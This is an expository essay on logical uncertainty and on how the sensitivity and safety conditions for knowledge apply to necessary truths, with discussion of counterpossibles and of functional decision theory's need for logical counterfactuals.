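# Logical Uncertainty: How a Reasoner with Limited Computation Can Be Reliable about Mathematics It Has Not Proved

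## What it means to be unsure of a truth that could not be otherwise

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, or about what a known computation will output. The usual example is a digit of pi. Anyone who knows that pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter has, in principle, enough information to work out its 87,653rd decimal digit. Few people have done so or could say whether the digit is odd or even.

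*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of pi with uncertainty about a coin toss. It describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire, and an observer who knows the program but cannot predict the output. If this is because the input depends on a coin tossed out of sight, the uncertainty is empirical, meaning that it concerns the outside world, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If it is because the program computes whether the digit is odd and the observer has not done the calculation, enough thinking will settle the matter. Until someone looks at the coin or does the calculation, 50% is a sensible answer to both questions. Most practical cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may be unsure about the steel and also about what the equations imply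 for steel of that quality.

Which mathematical facts a reasoner can work out depends on how much it can compute. In 1853 William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, sent to the printer a value of pi to 607 decimal places, more than anyone had written out before (Samora, 2026, *The Afterlife of Pi*). The 87,653rd digit was far beyond what he could compute. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the record as 314 trillion digits, which a single server produced in nearly 110 days. The 87,653rd digit is the same now as it was in 1853, and a person who has neither computed it nor looked it up is still as unsure of it as Shanks was. Such a person is a bounded reasoner, meaning a person or program whose limited time and memory keep it from knowing every consequence of what it believes. The opposite idealisation, a reasoner certain of every consequence, is called logical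 omniscience.

### Necessary truths and possible worlds

The coin could have landed the other way up, but the digit could not have been different. Philosophers express this difference using possible worlds, which are complete and fully specific ways that things could have gone. *Varieties of Modality* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a statement as necessary if it is true in all possible worlds, and contingent if it is true in some but not all. "The coin landed heads" is therefore contingent, while "7 is prime" is necessary. The common view is that every other truth of mathematics is necessary too.

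"Could" has a second use, which is to describe what a person has not ruled out, and it causes confusion here. A detective who says that Fred cannot be the killer means that the evidence rules Fred out, not that Fred could never have become a murderer had his life gone differently. Similarly, someone who says that the digit could be odd or could be even means that she has not yet ruled out either possibility.

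Learning about the weather or a coin toss can be described as ruling out possible worlds. A person who has not looked outside must allow for worlds with rain and worlds without, and seeing rain through the window rules out the dry ones. This description fails for a digit of pi, because if the digit is odd, it is odd in every world. Computing it rules out none of them, so by this account someone who spent an afternoon on the calculation learned nothing. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a similar problem in information theory, where a deterministic computation cannot yield more information than its input already contained. The paper replies that the mathematician is uncertain about a conjecture, not the data, and has degrees of confidence in many connected statements. Proving a consequence of the conjecture raises confidence in it, and refuting one lowers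 that confidence, to zero if the conjecture certainly implies the consequence. This seems to describe correctly how mathematicians work, but it leaves open how confident they should be in each statement.

Some philosophers doubt that every mathematical question has a necessary answer. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is the standard hard case because the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. It may have an answer that only our cognitive limits hide from us, or its terms may not be definite enough to make it true or false. This doubt does not apply to a digit of pi, because a finite calculation produces the answer.

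Philosophers of knowledge also call some worlds close, or nearby. How close a world is depends largely on the belief, who holds it, when, and by what method. A world in which a reader consults the same page of digits but accidentally reads the line below is close to the actual one, while a world in which she never learned to read is far from it. The digit is the same in both worlds, and only her belief about it can differ.

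### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a statement is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for the 10^100th digit of pi and expects them to give each of the ten possible values a credence of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random and nobody at the time had proved that pi's digits follow the statistics of a random sequence. Credences can also favor one answer over another. For a large number N that nobody has tested, a reasonable credence that it is prime is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, because roughly that share of numbers near N are prime. For N near 10^100, this is about 1 in 230.

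Thinking can change a credence by a definite amount, without any new measurement. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and who is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this check. Suppose that before the check, the person also had a 10% credence that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway. The total credence that it would pass was then 60%, so once it passes, the credence that it is correct rises to 50/60, or about 83%.

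One defence of giving a credence of 1/10 to the claim that some remote digit of pi is a 7, though the claim has always been either true or false, appeals to calibration. A reasoner is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives credence p, a share of about p are true. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a reasoner is not particularly reliable if the claims it puts at 30% turn out to be true 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together, so a single digit cannot show whether a credence of 1/10 was calibrated. Calibration is also possible without any knowledge of the individual cases. Someone who answers "50%" every time they are asked whether a digit of pi is odd will be well calibrated as long as about half of the digits are odd.

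### Proof and computation

Whether a reasoner has proved something depends on what the reasoner may assume. For the natural numbers, the standard list of assumptions is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It contains basic rules for counting up by one, adding and multiplying, along with induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. For instance, we can prove by induction that every number is even or odd, since 0 is even and adding 1 turns an even number into an odd one and an odd number into an even one. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express, but a machine can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

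A statement can be true and still not follow from these axioms. Goodstein's theorem is a good example because it is about ordinary numbers. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2. To get the next number, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for longer than any computer could follow. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that nobody can prove this from PA alone.

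Kurt Gödel had already proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this result concerns one system of axioms at a time, so it does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, as people often assume. Goodstein, for example, proved his theorem by methods stronger than PA's. PA can settle any digit of pi, because one can turn the steps of a finished calculation into a proof in PA, so a bounded reasoner who is unsure of a digit lacks only the time to calculate it.

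A problem is computable if one fixed mechanical procedure gives the right answer in every case after finitely many steps. Finding the nth digit of pi is computable, but deciding whether an equation has whole-number solutions is not, even if the equation uses only addition and multiplication. Trial and error shows that x² + y² = 2 has four such solutions and x² + y² = 3 has none, but in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no single procedure works for all equations of this type. Provability in PA is not computable either. A machine can list the theorems of PA one after another, but no machine can determine, for every statement, whether it will ever appear on the list, so someone waiting for a proof may never learn that none exists.

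Computability doesn't consider how many steps a procedure takes, but Aaronson (2011) argues at length in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this matters to the nature of mathematical knowledge. The usual dividing line between practical and impractical procedures is polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, or 10,000 when n is 100. Searching for a divisor of a 100-digit number by trying every candidate up to its square root can take 10^50 steps, and two more digits make the search ten times longer. A person can know exactly how to do both calculations but be able to finish only the multiplication.

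### Beliefs without proof

An intuitive mathematical belief, in the broad sense, is one that a reasoner holds without having proved it, whether or not it came from a flash of insight. Confidence in axioms is an example. People accept induction because it seems right about the natural numbers, and many set theorists find it plausible that certain enormous infinite sets exist, even though the usual axioms do not guarantee that they do.

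Confidence in an unproved conjecture is another case of this uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues gave two examples in 2016. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, which had much evidence and no proof. The other was the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, and wondered whether anyone could work out by how much.

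Expectations about long computations, such as the probability of 1/10 that a remote digit has a given value, are the easiest intuitive beliefs to check, because the computations finish and we can score many predictions against the results. Conjectures are harder to learn from, because mathematicians settle them one at a time, sometimes after more than a century, and the settled ones may not resemble the rest. Axioms can hardly be scored at all, because no later theorem confirms them outright, although a contradiction would refute them.

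### Three questions about reliability

People who ask whether such beliefs are reliable may be asking about one particular belief, about a method, or about the match between credences and frequencies. Suppose a printed table lists whether each of the first 100,000 digits of pi is odd or even, and one entry in a hundred is wrong. A reader looks up the 87,653rd digit and believes what she finds. The reliability of that belief depends on that entry and on how she read it. The reliability of her method, looking digits up in the table, depends on all 100,000 entries, and the method is right 99% of the time. The match between her credences and frequencies also depends on how sure she is. She is calibrated if she is 99% sure of each answer, but overconfident if she is always certain, even though she uses the same table. Her neighbour, who never opens the table and always answers "50%", may also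 be calibrated, but cannot learn which digits are odd that way.

Philosophers call reliability about a single statement local and reliability across many statements global. According to *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske hold that knowledge requires only local reliability, Colin McGinn holds that it requires only global reliability, and Alvin Goldman holds that it requires both.

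Local reliability is too easy to achieve with necessary truths. A method is locally reliable about a given statement if it produces enough true beliefs in that statement compared with false ones. Suppose the digit is odd. Then every belief that it is odd is true in every possible world, whether the believer calculated the digit, read it in the table or guessed out of superstition. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different, so any unreliability must lie in the reasoner, who might have made a mistake or might have used the same method on another digit and got it wrong.

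Researchers on idealised agents and philosophers of knowledge reached this problem separately. The statistician Leonard Savage, an early forerunner of the agent researchers, complained that probability theory seemed to require a person betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this complaint in 1967. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, approach the same difficulty through two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game he can hold entirely in his mind. He may not know which game it is, but he knows what any given game will do when he presses a button. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it, so she cannot work everything out in advance. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes the resulting task as assigning something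 like probabilities to statements that an agent has not yet proved or disproved, such as the statement that another program will cooperate with it.

Nozick, Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard wanted to explain why a belief that is true only by luck falls short of knowledge. They all looked for the explanation in what the believer would have believed, or could easily have believed, in other possible worlds. Nozick admitted that his condition could not apply to necessary truths, since there is no world in which they are false. The survey of related work in *Logical Induction* goes back as far as Bernoulli but mentions none of these four philosophers.

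## Sensitivity: would the belief change if the claim were false?

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed a way to identify beliefs that are true only by luck, which is to check whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this test as a necessary condition for knowledge: a person S knows a claim p by a method M only if S would not believe p by M if p were false. In symbols this is ¬p □→ ¬B(p), where ¬ means "not", B(p) means that S believes p by M, and □→ means "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". Philosophers call a belief that passes the test sensitive.

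Roland and Cogburn illustrate the test with a stopped clock in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*. Sam walks past Big Ben at three o'clock, sees that it shows three and believes it, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Had he walked past at 2:55, he would still have seen it show three and formed the same belief, which would have been false. His belief is therefore not sensitive, and he does not know the time. If the clock had been working, he would have seen 2:55 and believed that instead, so his belief at three o'clock would have been sensitive. The test distinguishes the two cases even though Sam has the same reasons for trusting the clock in both.

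The words "by a method M" matter too. In *A Defence of the Sensitivity Analysis of Knowledge*, Wallace uses the case of a friend who is nearly always late to explain why we have to hold the method fixed. The friend phones her host to say that she will be late, which seems a good way for him to know. But if she had been on time and not phoned, he would still have expected her to be late, out of habit. If she had been on time and he had relied on what she told him, he would not have believed that she would be late.

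### Why every necessary truth passes

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of such conditionals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. To judge "if p were the case, q would be the case", we take the possible worlds where p holds, find those most similar to the actual world, and check whether q holds in them. Stalnaker assumed that there is a single most similar world, while Lewis allowed for ties.

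Roland and Cogburn apply this account to a second case, in which Sam goes home later the same day and uses his calculator to check whether 131,071 is prime. A neighbour's experiments have damaged its circuit board, so it displays "prime" whatever number he enters. 131,071 happens to be prime, so Sam again gets a true belief from a broken instrument.

To judge the conditional "if 131,071 were not prime, Sam would not believe, by using this calculator, that it is", we check whether Sam lacks the belief in the closest worlds where 131,071 is not prime. There are no such worlds, because the number has the same divisors in every world. Nothing therefore makes the conditional false, and Lewis counts it as true. Stalnaker reached the same result by assigning every impossible supposition to an "absurd world" in which all statements hold. Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true.

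This reasoning does not depend on the calculator. Sam's belief would still have passed the test if he had tossed a coin or consulted a dream. On the standard account, the conditional "if 131,071 were not prime, Sam would still believe that it is" is also true, for the same reason. It describes exactly what is wrong with the damaged calculator, but it is equally true of a working one. Roland and Cogburn conclude that the test makes knowledge of necessary truths "cheap, easy, and universal".

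Nozick exempted necessary truths from the sensitivity condition and relied instead on a companion requirement, that S would still believe p by the same method in nearby worlds where p is true. This rules out a lucky guess, since a guesser could easily have guessed differently. But it does not rule out Sam's belief, because the damaged calculator would have displayed "prime" every time he asked.

### Impossible worlds

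Anyone who wants to keep the test for mathematics has to make sense of counterpossibles, which are conditionals with an impossible "if" part. People do not ordinarily treat them all as true. Roland and Cogburn's example is the claim that if Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, his *Leviathan* would have been a more important book than Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compasses. Still, the conditional seems false, since a success in geometry would have done little for a book about politics.

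In 1997 Daniel Nolan proposed adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that every impossibility holds in at least one of them. We can then judge counterpossibles much as Lewis judged other conditionals, by looking at the most similar worlds in which the "if" part holds. Because there are now worlds to look at, some counterpossibles come out false. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* lists several later accounts of this type, by Krakauer, Brogaard and Salerno, Kment, and Berto and colleagues.

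We can apply such an account to Sam only if we know which impossible worlds are most similar to ours. If 131,071 were not prime, what a working calculator would show depends on how we measure similarity. If similarity means keeping the physics of the circuits as it is, the same currents flow as in our world and the screen shows "prime", so the working calculator fails Nozick's test along with the damaged one. If similarity means keeping the connection between the circuits and the arithmetic they carry out, the working calculator shows "not prime" and passes, while the damaged one fails. The second measure gives the result we want, but our only reason for choosing it seems to be that we already know which calculator is reliable.

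Similarity depends on context for ordinary conditionals too. If Caesar had commanded in Iraq, would he have used nuclear weapons or built walls around the cities? Roland and Cogburn observe that the answer depends on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his strategy in Gaul. But historical records describe what Caesar did in Gaul, whereas there is no record of how calculators behave when 131,071 is composite, because it is prime.

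Wallace thinks that defenders of sensitivity don't have to wait for a finished theory of impossible worlds. Possible worlds are a tool for modelling conditionals, and a tool can fail. If a mathematician's model of a physical system requires dividing by zero at certain values, she concludes that the model is flawed there, not that the system behaves strangely. Wallace's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose Fermat believed it because he was vain and believed every conjecture that bore his name. We can see without a theory of impossible worlds that he would have believed it even if it were false.

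This is persuasive for beliefs that rest on vanity, which has nothing to do with whether the theorem is true, but it helps less with beliefs that rest on partial evidence. By 1993, shortly before Andrew Wiles completed his proof, computers had confirmed the theorem for every exponent up to four million. People who trusted it on that basis would not have believed it if it had failed at n = 5, because the computations would have revealed the failure, but they would still have believed it if it had first failed at some exponent above four million. Both cases are impossible, and it is hard to see what could make one of them closer to the actual world than the other.

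### The case for triviality

Timothy Williamson defends the standard account and thinks our impressions of counterpossibles mislead us. In one of his examples, someone answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7. It seems false that if 5 + 7 were 13, she would have got the sum right. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. So if she had given 0 right answers, she would have given 1.

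Williamson also points to proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, we suppose that there is one, multiply together all the primes up to it and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of those primes, so it must have a larger prime factor. Mathematicians readily say "if there were a largest prime, there would be a larger one", and they use ordinary logic at every step. If we judged the conditional by worlds where logic fails, the argument might no longer work. Williamson suggests that some counterpossibles sound false because we treat "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" as incompatible. This rule of thumb works when A is possible, but we keep applying it when A is impossible.

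Defenders of impossible worlds can reply that the subtractions from 5 + 7 = 13 assume that the rest of arithmetic stays the same, which is the point in dispute. They can also accept the proof about primes and say that someone who gives a proof considers only worlds where its rules of inference still work. This seems to me a fair answer to the charge that impossible worlds would undermine mathematics, but they still have to say which parts of arithmetic remain true under each impossible supposition.

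Kocurek prefers to avoid impossible worlds. In an approach developed with Ethan Jerzak, a person who entertains an impossible supposition is trying out a different interpretation of its words. For example, "if 1 were prime, numbers would not have unique prime factorisations" is correct under a convention that counts 1 as prime, because 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. The approach works well when the supposition concerns a convention. It is less clear which reinterpretation would make 131,071 composite and still leave a question that the calculator could answer correctly or incorrectly.

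### A program that outputs 0

A bounded reasoner may be in a better position, because it does not yet know which of its suppositions are impossible. Suppose a program divides 131,071 by every whole number from 2 to 362, then outputs 1 if it finds a divisor and 0 if it does not. It can stop at 362 because 363² is larger than 131,071. In fact, the program outputs 0.

If we add "this program outputs 1" to PA as an extra axiom, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, because PA already proves that the program outputs 0. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement. But a reasoner that works through the program needs 361 divisions to reach the contradiction, and before then it can draw sensible conclusions. It can infer that a second program that doubles the first one's output will output 2. If it knows that a working calculator gives correct answers and that Sam's always displays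 "prime", it can infer that the working one would display "not prime" and Sam's would still display "prime", which are the results Nozick's test should have given.

So the supposition that the claim is false is usable here, but fragile, partly because the contradiction can take far fewer steps to reach than the program's running time suggests. The number 131,071 is 2¹⁷ − 1, and numbers of this form have a special primality test. The test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares and subtracts 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 131,071. After 15 rounds the result is 0, which proves that the number is prime. A reasoner that knows this test needs only those 15 rounds, instead of 361 divisions, to reach the contradiction. For other calculations, such as applying a scrambling function to its own output a trillion times, nobody knows a shortcut.

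The conclusions also depend on how the reasoner describes the calculator. If the reasoner has a wiring diagram but doesn't know that the calculator gives correct answers, it will have to simulate the circuits, and the simulation will end with "prime" on the screen.

A more serious difficulty is that the supposition stops working once the reasoner has done the calculation, which is when its belief has the best support. The reasoner could set the calculation aside and judge the calculators as someone who had not done it would. For that person, "if 131,071 were not prime" describes a case not yet ruled out, and the answer is naturally expressed as a probability. Given that the number is not prime, the damaged calculator is certain to display "prime" and a working one is very unlikely to. These probabilities distinguish the calculators, but they no longer describe what would happen in another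 world. They depend on the credences of whoever is judging, and across many numbers they become an error rate.

### Counterfactuals about an algorithm's output

Some decision theorists need an "if" of this kind to say what an agent should do. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a theory that depends on it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent following the theory considers every place where its decision algorithm runs and picks the output that would work out best overall, according to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017).

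The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is in them. Functional decision theorists reason that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, so if the algorithm output "take one box", the predictor would have foreseen this and the million would be there.

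An algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so if the algorithm outputs "take one box", a conditional that begins "if it output 'take both'" is a counterpossible. Treating counterpossibles as vacuously true would be dangerous. Suppose that an agent can take $5 or $10 and has become certain that it will take the $5. "If I take the $10, something terrible will happen" is then true in the logician's sense, because its "if" part is false. An agent that acts on this will take the $5, which makes its certainty correct.

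Proponents of functional decision theory acknowledge the gap. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) write that a full specification of the theory needs non-trivial counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph to represent how changing one mathematical quantity would affect others. Scientists can infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for mathematical dependencies. They called finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

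Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that asking what would follow if a program returned a different output is not a well-posed question. The reasoning takes place in a theory like PA, which can prove what every halting program returns and therefore refutes the supposition of a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical", but Taylor thinks it is philosophical. Taylor concludes that nobody can adequately formalise functional decision theory, because it needs an answer to this question.

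It is hard to write an explicit rule for working out what would follow if a true mathematical claim were false. Let A be a program that outputs 0, and let B be a larger program that uses A. To find out what B would output if A output 1, we could replace every copy of A inside B with a program that outputs 1. However, B might contain A in disguise, as when a predictor runs the same algorithm in different code, and the replacement would miss that copy. We could allow B to be rewritten first as any program with the same output, but then the answer would depend on which rewrite we chose. For example, we could disguise every copy of A in B and then add 7 × A to the result, which leaves the output the same because A outputs 0. Replacing the one visible copy of A with 1 would then raise the answer by 7, and we could get any other answer by changing the multiplier.

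A bounded reasoner that has not run A cannot yet justify this rewriting, because it cannot prove that 7 × A is 0. That blocks the trick for a while, but it also makes the counterfactual depend on what the reasoner has not worked out.

Another reply is that useful counterfactuals come from models that leave out the decision-maker. In the short story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a customer sues a robot that promised the shortest delivery route and took an hour. The customer's simulation of the pizza's flight shows that a different launch would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that a complete simulation of its station, including its own programming, could never contain that launch. The judge accepts the flight simulation anyway, which is sensible because the pizza's flight does not depend on how the robot decides. In Newcomb's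 problem, the prediction does depend on how the agent decides, so a model that leaves out the agent's algorithm must still specify how the predictor changes with it, and Taylor's question arises again.

Kocurek is more optimistic. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worries that an agent who supposes both A and not-A seems to give each a probability of 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent may be using "not" in an unusual way under that supposition, while the theorist describing the agent uses it normally and can keep the usual laws. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might find the right graph by learning which graphs lead to the best results in typical situations. That could make the agents successful, but it would not answer Taylor, who doubts that there is a fact about what would follow, and so doubts that there is a right graph to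 find.

Kocurek's stronger point is that most agents don't need counterpossibles. "My decision algorithm" can mean the function that an agent actually uses, or whichever algorithm it uses in the world under consideration. On the second reading, "if my decision algorithm output 'take both'" describes a real possibility, because the agent could have had a different algorithm, and the predictor would have responded to that one. The advice in Newcomb's problem stays the same. Kocurek concedes that this reading may not suit an artificial agent that can inspect its own source code and is certain which function it runs. Such agents were the original reason for developing the theory.

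The same approach applies to Sam's case. The number 131,071 is prime in every possible world, but Sam could have entered a different number. If that number had not been prime, a working calculator would have shown that it wasn't, but his would still have displayed "prime".

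## Safety: could the same method easily have gone wrong?

Sam could easily have entered a different number, and his damaged calculator would then have misled him. Many philosophers now judge whether a belief is lucky by asking whether the person could easily have made a mistake. They call a belief safe if the believer could not easily have held it falsely.

The main defenders of this condition are Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. For Sosa, S's belief that p is safe if S would not believe p without p being true (in symbols, B(p) □→ p). Williamson holds that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Pritchard considers the nearby possible worlds in which S forms a belief about p in the same way as in the actual world. He counts the belief as safe if it is true in most of those worlds and in all of the very closest.

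These versions of safety tolerate different amounts of error. On Pritchard's account of luck, a person is luckier to survive a sniper's bullet that misses by a centimetre than one that misses by a metre, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit. He therefore allows a few false beliefs in the less close worlds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa and Williamson allow none in any close world. Williamson does not offer safety as a test for knowledge, because we need some view about who knows what before we can decide which cases are similar.

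In ordinary logic, Sosa's formula would be equivalent to the formula for sensitivity, but this equivalence fails for counterfactual conditionals. Suppose Boris wants to avoid Olga, and Olga would like to see him. It might be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone, but it does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too. A belief can therefore meet one condition and not the other. Suppose Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to show her temperature correctly as 38 °C. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. It is still unsafe if in some other close world she reads the thermometer and it misleads her.

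Sosa thought that safety would also do better than sensitivity with mathematics. Sensitivity requires us to suppose that a necessary truth is false, whereas safety only requires us to suppose that someone believes it, which is possible.

### A theorem believed because a coin landed heads

*Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* (Ball 2016) describes a mathematician who thinks her fair coin is an oracle. She decides to believe Fermat's Last Theorem if the next toss lands heads and to believe it is false if the toss lands tails. The coin lands heads, so she believes the theorem. Her belief is true, but it is obviously not knowledge.

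Yet her belief in that theorem, considered alone, is safe by all three definitions. The theorem is true in every possible world, so it is true in every close world in which she believes it. Roland and Cogburn point out that a conditional is trivially true when its "if" part is impossible, which made sensitivity empty for mathematics, or when its "then" part is necessary, which makes safety empty too.

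Defenders of safety can correctly reply that they offered it only as a necessary condition for knowledge, but they still cannot explain what is wrong with the mathematician's belief. Pritchard at first limited his condition to contingent truths. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, replies that some contingent truths raise the same difficulty. For example, Fred is colour-blind and cannot tell green from red, but he believes that the frog in front of him is green. He could not easily have been wrong, because every frog that could easily have been there is green.

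### No false belief by the same method

Williamson's repair counts false beliefs in other statements, as long as the same method could easily have produced them. Pritchard later adopted a similar repair. Williamson's repair gets both the coin case and Sam's case right. If the coin had landed tails, the mathematician would have used the same method to reach the false belief that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Sam could easily have entered 131,073, which is 3 × 43,691, and his calculator would have displayed "prime".

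Roland and Cogburn challenge the repair with a benevolent demon who ensures that Sam's broken calculator shows only correct answers. Sam then could not easily form a false belief by consulting it, but they think he still lacks knowledge. A demon could likewise make the coin land heads for every true statement and tails for every false one.

One could leave the demon out of the description of Sam's method, so that worlds in which the calculator errs become relevant again. But Williamson and Pritchard both let a method include facts outside the believer's head, so they would need a reason to leave out the demon while keeping the circuits of a working calculator. Mawson (2014), in *Safety and Knowledge of God*, doubts that the example supports Roland and Cogburn's argument, because consulting a calculator run by a truthful demon may be a different method from consulting one run by a whimsical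 demon. It is also not obvious that Sam lacks knowledge, since a reliable demon does the job that circuits do in other calculators.

Pritchard also requires that a belief come from the believer's own reliable abilities. He introduced this requirement for the case of Temp, who reads a room's temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the heating to match each reading. Temp's beliefs are safe, but they should depend on the room's temperature, and instead the helper changes the temperature to match them. Roland and Cogburn grant that the requirement may explain why Temp does not know the temperature, but argue that this explanation fails for Sam. Even a demon cannot make a composite number prime, so he has to fit the calculator's display to the arithmetic, and Sam does exactly what he would do with a working calculator.

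Mawson argues that once the repair counts false beliefs in other statements, it no longer matters that Fermat's Last Theorem is a necessary truth. It matters only whether the process that produced the belief is reliable, as an older theory of knowledge called process reliabilism holds. Pritchard replied that his view still differs, because reliabilists usually measure reliability by probabilities and he measures it by nearby worlds.

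### Which method did she use?

The repair works only if we can say what the mathematician's method was. If it was "believe whatever the coin indicates", she could easily have gone wrong. If it was "believe Fermat's Last Theorem when the coin lands heads", it leads to a true belief in every world where she uses it, and her belief is safe again. If it was "form beliefs about mathematics", it covers her careful proofs as well as her coin tosses, and the coin tosses would make even the beliefs she reached by proof unsafe. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such descriptions the generality problem.

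Sometimes we seem to need descriptions of a method that include its result, such as "when the coin lands heads", though it would be natural to forbid them. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses a case in which Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a game ended, and he correctly tells her that it was a tie. The customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores, and he could easily have given her a false score. Mia seems to know that the game was a tie. Her belief is unsafe if her method was asking a customer, but safe if her method was asking a customer and hearing that the game was a tie. The second description includes the result. The case comes from Bernecker (2020), who argues in *Against global method safety* that the method-relative condition is too restrictive.

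The opposite mistake is to describe a method so narrowly that the description leaves out the luck. In Hirvelä's example, Tom picks a thermometer at random from a box and correctly reads his temperature as 38.2 °C. He doesn't know that it is the only one in the box that works. If we describe his method as using that particular thermometer, it could not easily have gone wrong, even though he could easily have picked a broken one.

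Williamson's fuller version also covers beliefs in similar statements formed in similar ways, which requires us to say which statements are similar. Hirvelä would count only beliefs that belong to the same inquiry and come from the same intellectually virtuous method. Zhao doubts any such rule will work. He describes an informant, Novak, who is reliable about the British intelligence service MI6 except on one point. Novak wrongly thinks MI6 keeps living brains in vats, and to hide this he tells his friend Roger that it does not. Roger's belief is true by luck, but Novak would not easily have given him a false belief about MI6. He could only have misled Roger about what Novak himself believes. Zhao argues that if we call Roger's belief unsafe for that reason, we must also deny knowledge to the pupils of a creationist who teaches evolution correctly without believing in it.

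### No false answer to the same question

Ball avoids some of these choices by defining safety in terms of questions. In Ball's simplest version, a belief that p is safe if the believer could not easily have had a false belief on the question whether p. The coin could easily have landed tails, and the mathematician would then have had a false belief about whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Her belief is therefore unsafe, and we don't need to decide how widely she might have used the coin.

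Sam's damaged calculator is a harder case for safety. It always displays "prime", so he could not easily have believed that 131,071 is composite. Ball replies first that Sam's belief is also a partial answer to the question "Which numbers are prime?", and that he could easily have answered that question falsely by entering a composite number. But this reply requires deciding which question counts, which is hardly easier than deciding which method counts. Ball's second, more modest reply is that safety is only a necessary condition, so it need not rule out every bad belief as long as it rules out some.

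Ball also needs a finer account of questions than the usual formal one, which treats a question as dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4 both hold in all possible worlds, so asking whether each is true divides the worlds in the same way and counts as the same question. On the usual account, anyone who could easily have made a mistake about one mathematical statement would therefore have an unsafe belief about every other.

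### What is possible for all the thinker knows

Suppose the mathematician's coin has heads on both sides, and she has no interest in any other theorem. She could not easily have reached a false belief by the same method or a false answer to the same question, but she still has no idea whether the theorem is true. Collin (2018) makes the same point in *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* with Gullible Joe, who believes every answer a toy fortune-telling ball gives. The ball gives only necessary truths, so Joe's method cannot lead him to a false belief in any possible world, but his beliefs are still true by luck.

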